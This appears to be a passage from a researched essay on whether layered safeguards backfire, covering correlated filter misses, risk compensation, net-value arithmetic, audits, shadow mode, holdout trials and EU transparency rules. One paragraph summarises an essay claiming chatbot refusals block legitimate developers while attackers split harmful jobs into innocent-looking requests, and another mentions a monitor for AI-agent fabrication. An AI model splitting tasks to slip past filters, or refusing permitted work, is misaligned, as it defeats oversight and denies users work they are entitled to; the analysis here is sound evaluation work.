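Bunn considers the multiplying versions more plausible, because many sites have large guard forces and the people who run them presumably don't find them useless. He also suggests that guards who expect to lose a fight may run away, so adding guards could make each one braver. There were no public data on the size of these effects, and he proposed collecting some through mock attacks. The people who review flags from automated monitors might slack off when another program is also watching, though the programs themselves don't.

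Sagan's main example of backups leading people to take more risks is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986. A joint in its booster rocket had two rubber seals. Engineers worried that cold would stop the first from sealing, and managers who had wanted to postpone the launch changed their minds when a colleague reminded them of the second, but the cold had weakened both. The sociologist Diane Vaughan attributes the decision to an organisation that had learned to accept risks as long as nobody could prove them unacceptable. Both explanations could be true, and one accident can't show how often backups encourage risk-taking.

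Taking more risk because a filter has been added is most dangerous when someone has assumed that the filters fail independently. Imagine a company that receives 1,000 harmful requests a month and has one filter that misses 10% of them, so 100 get through. It adds a second filter with the same miss rate, expects the two together to miss only 1%, and opens its product to ten times as many people. If harmful requests also grow tenfold, the company expects 100 misses a month, as before. But if the correlation between the filters' misses is 0.5, 550 get through, and adding the second filter has made things worse by encouraging the company to expand.

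*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) tested all three mechanisms in a computer simulation of a guarded site and found support for two. Spreading failures could make extra guards backfire, and neglected duty wasted effort and made the spreading failures worse. Bolder operation alone did not cause a backfire. A simulation can only show what follows from its assumptions, so this one mainly tests Sagan's logic rather than how real sites behave.

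### What a second layer is still worth

Sagan's argument is a warning to think before adding a layer, and Bunn points out that it isn't a recommendation against more guards. A second filter catches some of the posts the first one misses unless both miss exactly the same ones. Even at a correlation of 0.5, it cuts misses from 10% to 5.5%, though with the false-positive rates used earlier it also raises false alarms from 5% to 7.4%. That trade-off may well be worthwhile if a miss is very harmful, but not otherwise. It is a mistake to claim that misses fall to 1%, which would happen only if the two filters missed posts independently.

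Yang's results suggest that safeguards are more likely to fail independently if they use different kinds of mechanism than if they only come from different brands. A fixed rule that matches dangerous commands and a language model that interprets meaning go wrong for different reasons. Using different evidence also helps keep safeguards independent. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* gives the example of a cooling failure that engineers can detect by flow, pressure or temperature, after which a separate system cuts the power. Similarly, Britain's tax authority had a payroll check that used records unrelated to air travel. Knight and Leveson add that hardware designers look for causes that could disable several parts at once and change the design to remove them, rather than relying on chance to make backups different. For filters, that would mean separate login services, updates on different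 days and, given Waymo's experience, enough reviewers for a day when every layer needs their help.

Disagreement between layers can be useful. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two programs controlled the signals around Gothenburg, and the lights turned red if the programs disagreed. This works because a red light is a fairly safe fallback for a train, but it doesn't protect against errors that both programs make.

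Diversity also can't replace accuracy. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) notes that a lower correlation may not mean fewer shared errors, and the joint-miss formula shows why. Two filters that each miss 20% with a correlation of 0.1 jointly miss 5.6%, while two that each miss 10% with a correlation of 0.4 jointly miss 4.6%. Among the AI moderators tested in *Safety-Flag* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 85% of harmless content and missed 8% of harmful content, while OLMo-2-7B wrongly flagged 10% and missed 54%. Although their errors differ so much, if either could block a post, the pair might catch only a little more than Llama alone and would still block at least 85% of harmless content.

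## How to tell whether a safeguard does more good than harm

Critics of a safeguard sometimes claim that it makes people less safe and should go. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. The safeguard often misfires, by raising false alarms or breaking down.
2. The misfires cost more than the harm it prevents.
3. No better design was available.
4. So people would be better off without it.

Most of the argument depends on comparing the harm a safeguard causes with the harm it prevents. Frequent misfires hardly matter if each one wastes a few seconds, but a single misfire that crashes 8.5 million computers can be enough to outweigh the benefits. The harm also has to affect safety. A filter that only wastes time may not be worth using, but it doesn't make anyone less safe. The premise about design affects what should happen next. Michigan's fraud system, MiDAS, may well have done more harm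 than good, but the agency's own consultant had proposed a version with a human examiner, so the agency didn't have to choose between MiDAS and nothing.

*The AI Safety Paradox*, an essay by an engineer at the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, makes a version of this argument about AI models. According to the essay, developers who see a chatbot refuse to write malicious code feel free to skip their own security controls. It adds that refusals block well-intentioned developers, while attackers split a harmful job into requests that each look innocent. If enough developers skipped their own controls, the refusals would do more harm than good, but the essay gives no evidence of how many do. It also rejects the premise that no better design exists, since it recommends automatic limits outside the model, such as caps on requests and restricted network access.

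Anthropic disputes the comparison of harms because it thinks misuse of its models in biology could be catastrophic. Even Hugging Face, whose staff met refusals during a break-in, didn't conclude that companies should remove their filters.

### Net value and rare failures

A simple way to settle such disputes, at least in principle, is to add up the effects over a given period:

net value = harm prevented − cost of false alarms − (probability of a system-wide failure × its damage)

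A safeguard that backfires in ordinary use adds harm, so the harm it prevents counts as negative. The burden of false alarms includes both collateral harm and the time people spend checking them.

Suppose a hospital group buys security software that prevents an average of $3,000 of damage a day, while its false alarms cost $1,000 a day. On ordinary days the group gains an average of $2,000, or $7.3 million over ten years. But suppose a faulty update could also shut down every hospital at once and cause $20 million of damage. The table shows how the ten-year result depends on the likelihood of such a shutdown.

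| Chance of a shutdown each year | Expected damage over ten years | Net value over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2 million | +$5.3 million |
| 3% | $6 million | +$1.3 million |
| 5% | $10 million | −$2.7 million |
| 10% | $20 million | −$12.7 million |

The software stops being worthwhile once the chance of a shutdown reaches 3.65% a year, or about one shutdown every 27 years. Experience is a poor guide to that risk, because even at 5% a year the group has a 60% chance of getting through the decade without a shutdown. Its managers would then see a $7.3 million gain and no reason to worry. A better design could also make the software worthwhile at 5%. If staged release cut the damage from a bad update to $2 million, the software would be worth $6.3 million over the decade.

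A clean record is weaker evidence about rare failures than people tend to assume. If something hasn't happened in *n* independent trials, a rough 95% upper limit on its probability is 3/*n*. So it would take about 80 years without a shutdown to be reasonably confident that the risk is below 3.65% a year. Pooling one year of records from 80 hospital groups wouldn't solve this, because they may all get the same faulty update on the same day.

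Tests of false alarms have a milder version of the problem. *BACGUARD* (2026) describes a tool that stops users of a web application from reaching data they have no right to see. The tool blocked none of 1,732 harmless requests in simulated traffic, which gave an upper limit of 0.22% on its false alarm rate by a slightly more cautious formula. On a site with a million harmless requests a day, that could still mean up to 2,200 false alarms daily.

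### Visible mistakes and invisible benefits

When a safeguard makes a mistake, the person it harms can often complain. Taki Allen could tell reporters that police handcuffed him after a gun detector's false alarm. If the same detector had persuaded another student to leave a pistol at home, nobody would have known to report it. This difference makes safeguards look worse than they are.

Companies can overestimate a safeguard's benefits by treating everything it blocks as harm prevented. Meta says it removed over 159 million scam advertisements in 2025. Some of those would have fooled nobody, and a scammer who loses one advertisement can post another, so the number of frauds prevented could be far smaller. Many of a filter's mistakes also go unnoticed, since users may never learn that it has shown their posts to fewer people.

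Collections of incidents, such as the AI Incident Database, can't give error rates. Suppose two gun detectors each have 20 reported false alarms, but one raised 100 alerts and the other raised 100,000. Reported false alarms make up 20% of the first detector's alerts and 0.02% of the second's, yet the collection would show 20 incidents for both. Which incidents get reported also depends on who complains and which stories interest journalists. Collections are still useful for finding out how safeguards fail, and one well-documented case is enough to show that a kind of failure is possible.

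In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy compares the unseen errors of moderation systems to the "dark figure" in crime statistics, meaning the crimes that nobody reports to the police. Criminologists have to estimate that figure from surveys. Platforms are better placed because they have a record of everything their systems did and can check a sample of it.

### Four ways to measure the effect

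The simplest method is a random audit. Reviewers take a random sample of removed posts, including those that nobody appealed, and judge each one again. If the filter's precision, the share of removals that were correct, is near 91%, they need about 3,100 posts to estimate it to within a percentage point. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company's precision figures come from such samples. Two people may label a post, and a third settles any disagreement. Meta says the measurement covers most of its enforcement, but not yet all. However large the sample, auditors who misunderstand a rule will also miss filter errors that reflect the same misunderstanding.

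Audits of posts that the filter left up can estimate how much it misses. Meta samples these posts too, and found that violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.15–0.16% of what users saw at the end of 2025 to 0.20–0.21% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta attributes the increase to world events. That may be right, but the sample can't show what users would have seen without the filter. Such audits also require reviewers to read the posts of people who are under no suspicion, which is easier to defend for public posts than for private messages.

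Engineers can also run a safeguard on real cases without letting it act, which is called shadow mode. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) reports a trial of a monitor that checks an AI agent's output for signs of fabrication. On the first day, a fixed rule against repeated text flagged star ratings, which legitimately recur across about ten sources. In normal operation, this false alarm would have recurred every day. The developers fixed the problem within hours, and the monitor then raised no alarms during a registered 26-day trial. That is good evidence about false alarms, but weak evidence about missed fabrication unless someone knows how much there was to catch.

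Hospitals protect patients from untested software by running it in shadow mode, where clinicians can't see its output. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a British evaluation that hid the AI's findings from radiologists, so the findings couldn't mislead them or delay anyone's care. But staff reviewed the findings only afterwards. If the AI had spotted a tumour that a radiologist missed, the patient might have lost time compared with getting an immediate warning.

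Shadow mode can't show how people respond to flags. *High Time for Pathology AI* makes this point about workload in pathology, and at Kenwood High School the problem was how people responded to the flag. Shadow mode also can't show how attackers would adapt, because they have no reason to adapt to a filter that blocks nothing. And a safeguard that takes no action can still do damage if it runs in a sensitive place, as happened with CrowdStrike's faulty rule, which was only meant to gather data.

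The most direct test is a randomised holdout, in which the operator withholds the safeguard from a random group and compares its results with everyone else's. *AI as an intervention* argues that developers should judge medical AI by what happens to patients. A holdout can measure that, but it is expensive.

Hospitals have run several such trials of an automated alarm for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. It goes off when a patient's level of creatinine, a waste product in the blood, changes in a way that suggests injury. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* reviews the earlier evidence. Seven of ten non-randomised studies found that patients did better with the alarm, but three randomised trials were less encouraging. In a 2021 trial, patients in non-teaching hospitals died at a higher rate when doctors received the alarm. A 2015 trial found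 that patients on surgical wards had more dialysis with the alarm.

If the alarm caused the extra deaths, it backfired in those hospitals, and neither an audit nor a trial in shadow mode would have revealed this. But researchers who look at several subgroups will sometimes find a difference by chance, so the result is concerning but not proof. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* notes that later trials raised doubts about whether the alarms affect mortality at all.

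Withholding a safeguard is easiest to justify when nobody knows whether it helps, as with the kidney alarm. It would be wrong for a platform to let known images of child abuse through to a control group. But the platform could randomise how it handles borderline posts, and a school district could randomise the order in which schools get a new detector.

Holdouts can also exaggerate a safeguard's benefit when attackers switch to unprotected targets. Suppose thieves attempt 1,000 frauds against each of two groups of shops, and one group then gets a filter. If the thieves shift 300 attempts to the other group, the protected shops face 700 and the unprotected ones 1,300. Comparing the groups suggests that the filter cut attempted fraud by almost half, but the total is still 2,000 attempts.

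Companies don't always publish enough for outsiders to judge such tests. *SIRF* (2026) describes an AI model that rechecks cases flagged by an older model on an online service. The newer model clears harmless cases equivalent to about 20% of the older model's false positives. The paper says it discloses how the developers randomised the live system but withholds exact volumes and confidence intervals, so readers can't tell how reliable the gain is.

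The last method is to rehearse a surge. Published examples for filters are hard to find, and the closest is probably Cloudflare's emergency drill for its staff. A social network could take the wildfire warnings that Facebook deleted, feed them into a copy of its filter at ten times the usual volume, and count how many get through. Waymo could send help requests from several hundred simulated cars within the same hour and time the answers. A rehearsal tests only the surges that somebody thought of, and it shouldn't occupy people needed for a real emergency. A practice gun alert should never reach armed police who don't know it is practice.

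### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

Outsiders can rarely run these tests, so they depend on what companies publish. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to report on their content moderation at least once a year. Under Article 15, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, the reports must include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of automated moderation. Small companies are exempt unless they run a very large platform (at least 45 million users in the EU). Very large platforms must also break the accuracy indicators down by official EU language.

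Companies used to choose the format of their transparency reports. Under the European Commission's *Implementing Regulation laying down templates concerning the transparency reporting obligations*, they had to start collecting data for a common template on July 1, 2025, and publish the first reports using it in early 2026. The template includes accuracy (the share of all decisions that were correct), precision and recall (the detection rate).

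*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the first results from eight large platforms. The table shows five of them. The last column is derived from the other three and isn't in the reports.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of test cases that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% at most |
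| YouTube, excluding ads | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | No possible value |

To see where the last column comes from, write *r* for recall and *p* for precision. For each case that broke the rules, the system makes 1 − *r* misses and *r*(1 − *p*)/*p* false alarms on average. Dividing the overall error rate by the sum of these two gives the share of cases that broke the rules:

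share = (1 − accuracy) / [(1 − *r*) + *r*(1 − *p*)/*p*]

If each platform calculated its accuracy, precision and recall from the same cases, TikTok tested its systems almost entirely on content that broke the rules and YouTube almost entirely on content that didn't, so comparing their accuracy is meaningless. A filter that never flagged anything would also score about 98.9% on YouTube's test. Snapchat's figures can't all describe the same cases, because its precision and recall imply an accuracy of at least about 89%, which is higher than the accuracy it reported.

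Wei, Zufall and Jia warned in *Operationalizing Content Moderation “Accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* that literal accuracy is unsuitable when violations are rare, and that the law doesn't specify which data companies should measure it on. TikTok's figures illustrate the second problem. TikTok (2025) reported 99.2% accuracy for the first half of 2025, but reported 91.8% for the second half under the new template. A change of definition seems more likely than a roughly tenfold rise in errors.

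Precision and recall are more useful. Judging by its recall, Facebook's automated systems missed nearly half of the content that broke its rules, though human reviewers may have caught some of it. If YouTube's recall figure were right, its automation would have caught about one violation in 670. That is hard to believe of a company that relies so heavily on automated removal, so YouTube probably measured something else. The breakdown by language could have shown where filters work badly, but only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official languages. X covered seven, and TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube reported by country.

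Successful appeals can show that a company makes more mistakes than it claims. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) point out in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* that when a company reverses a removal on the original evidence, it admits a mistake. Any wrongful removals that nobody appealed would add to the total. If a company removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of those removals on the original evidence, at least 4.7% were wrong, and it has missed a 3% target. Even if a third of the reversals were themselves mistakes, the error rate would still be above 3%.

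The three researchers, who work at Meta, note that the DSA doesn't require companies to set such a target in advance, so companies usually have no target to miss. The DSA also seems to let a company define accuracy as the share of its decisions that nobody overturned, so the company could raise its score by granting fewer appeals. Agarwal and colleagues cite the European Commission's count of about 165 million contested decisions over two years, of which platforms reversed about 30%.

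Even perfect figures of this kind would fill in only part of the net-value formula. They help to count false alarms and misses, but deleting an evacuation notice counts the same as deleting a joke. Six-month averages provide almost no information about the worst day, and no error rate gives the probability that the whole system will fail.

### The AI Act's postponed duties

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act deals more directly with breakdowns. It applies to "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Software that detects cheating in exams counts as high-risk, so a system like the one ETS used might be covered in the EU. Ordinary social-media filters don't appear to be covered.

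The European Commission's *Article 15* requires providers to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, state it in the instructions for use, and make their systems as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Backup or fail-safe plans are one way to achieve this resilience, but they aren't compulsory. The article sets no minimum accuracy. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) argue that no purely technical test could determine one, because somebody has to decide which errors matter most and who should bear the risk.

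None of these duties applies yet. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed them, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists start dates of December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

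*Recital 75* of the EU AI Act, as published by Mishcon de Reya, describes a fail-safe plan as a way for a system to "safely interrupt its operation" when something is wrong. That leaves open whether an interrupted safeguard should block everything or let everything through.
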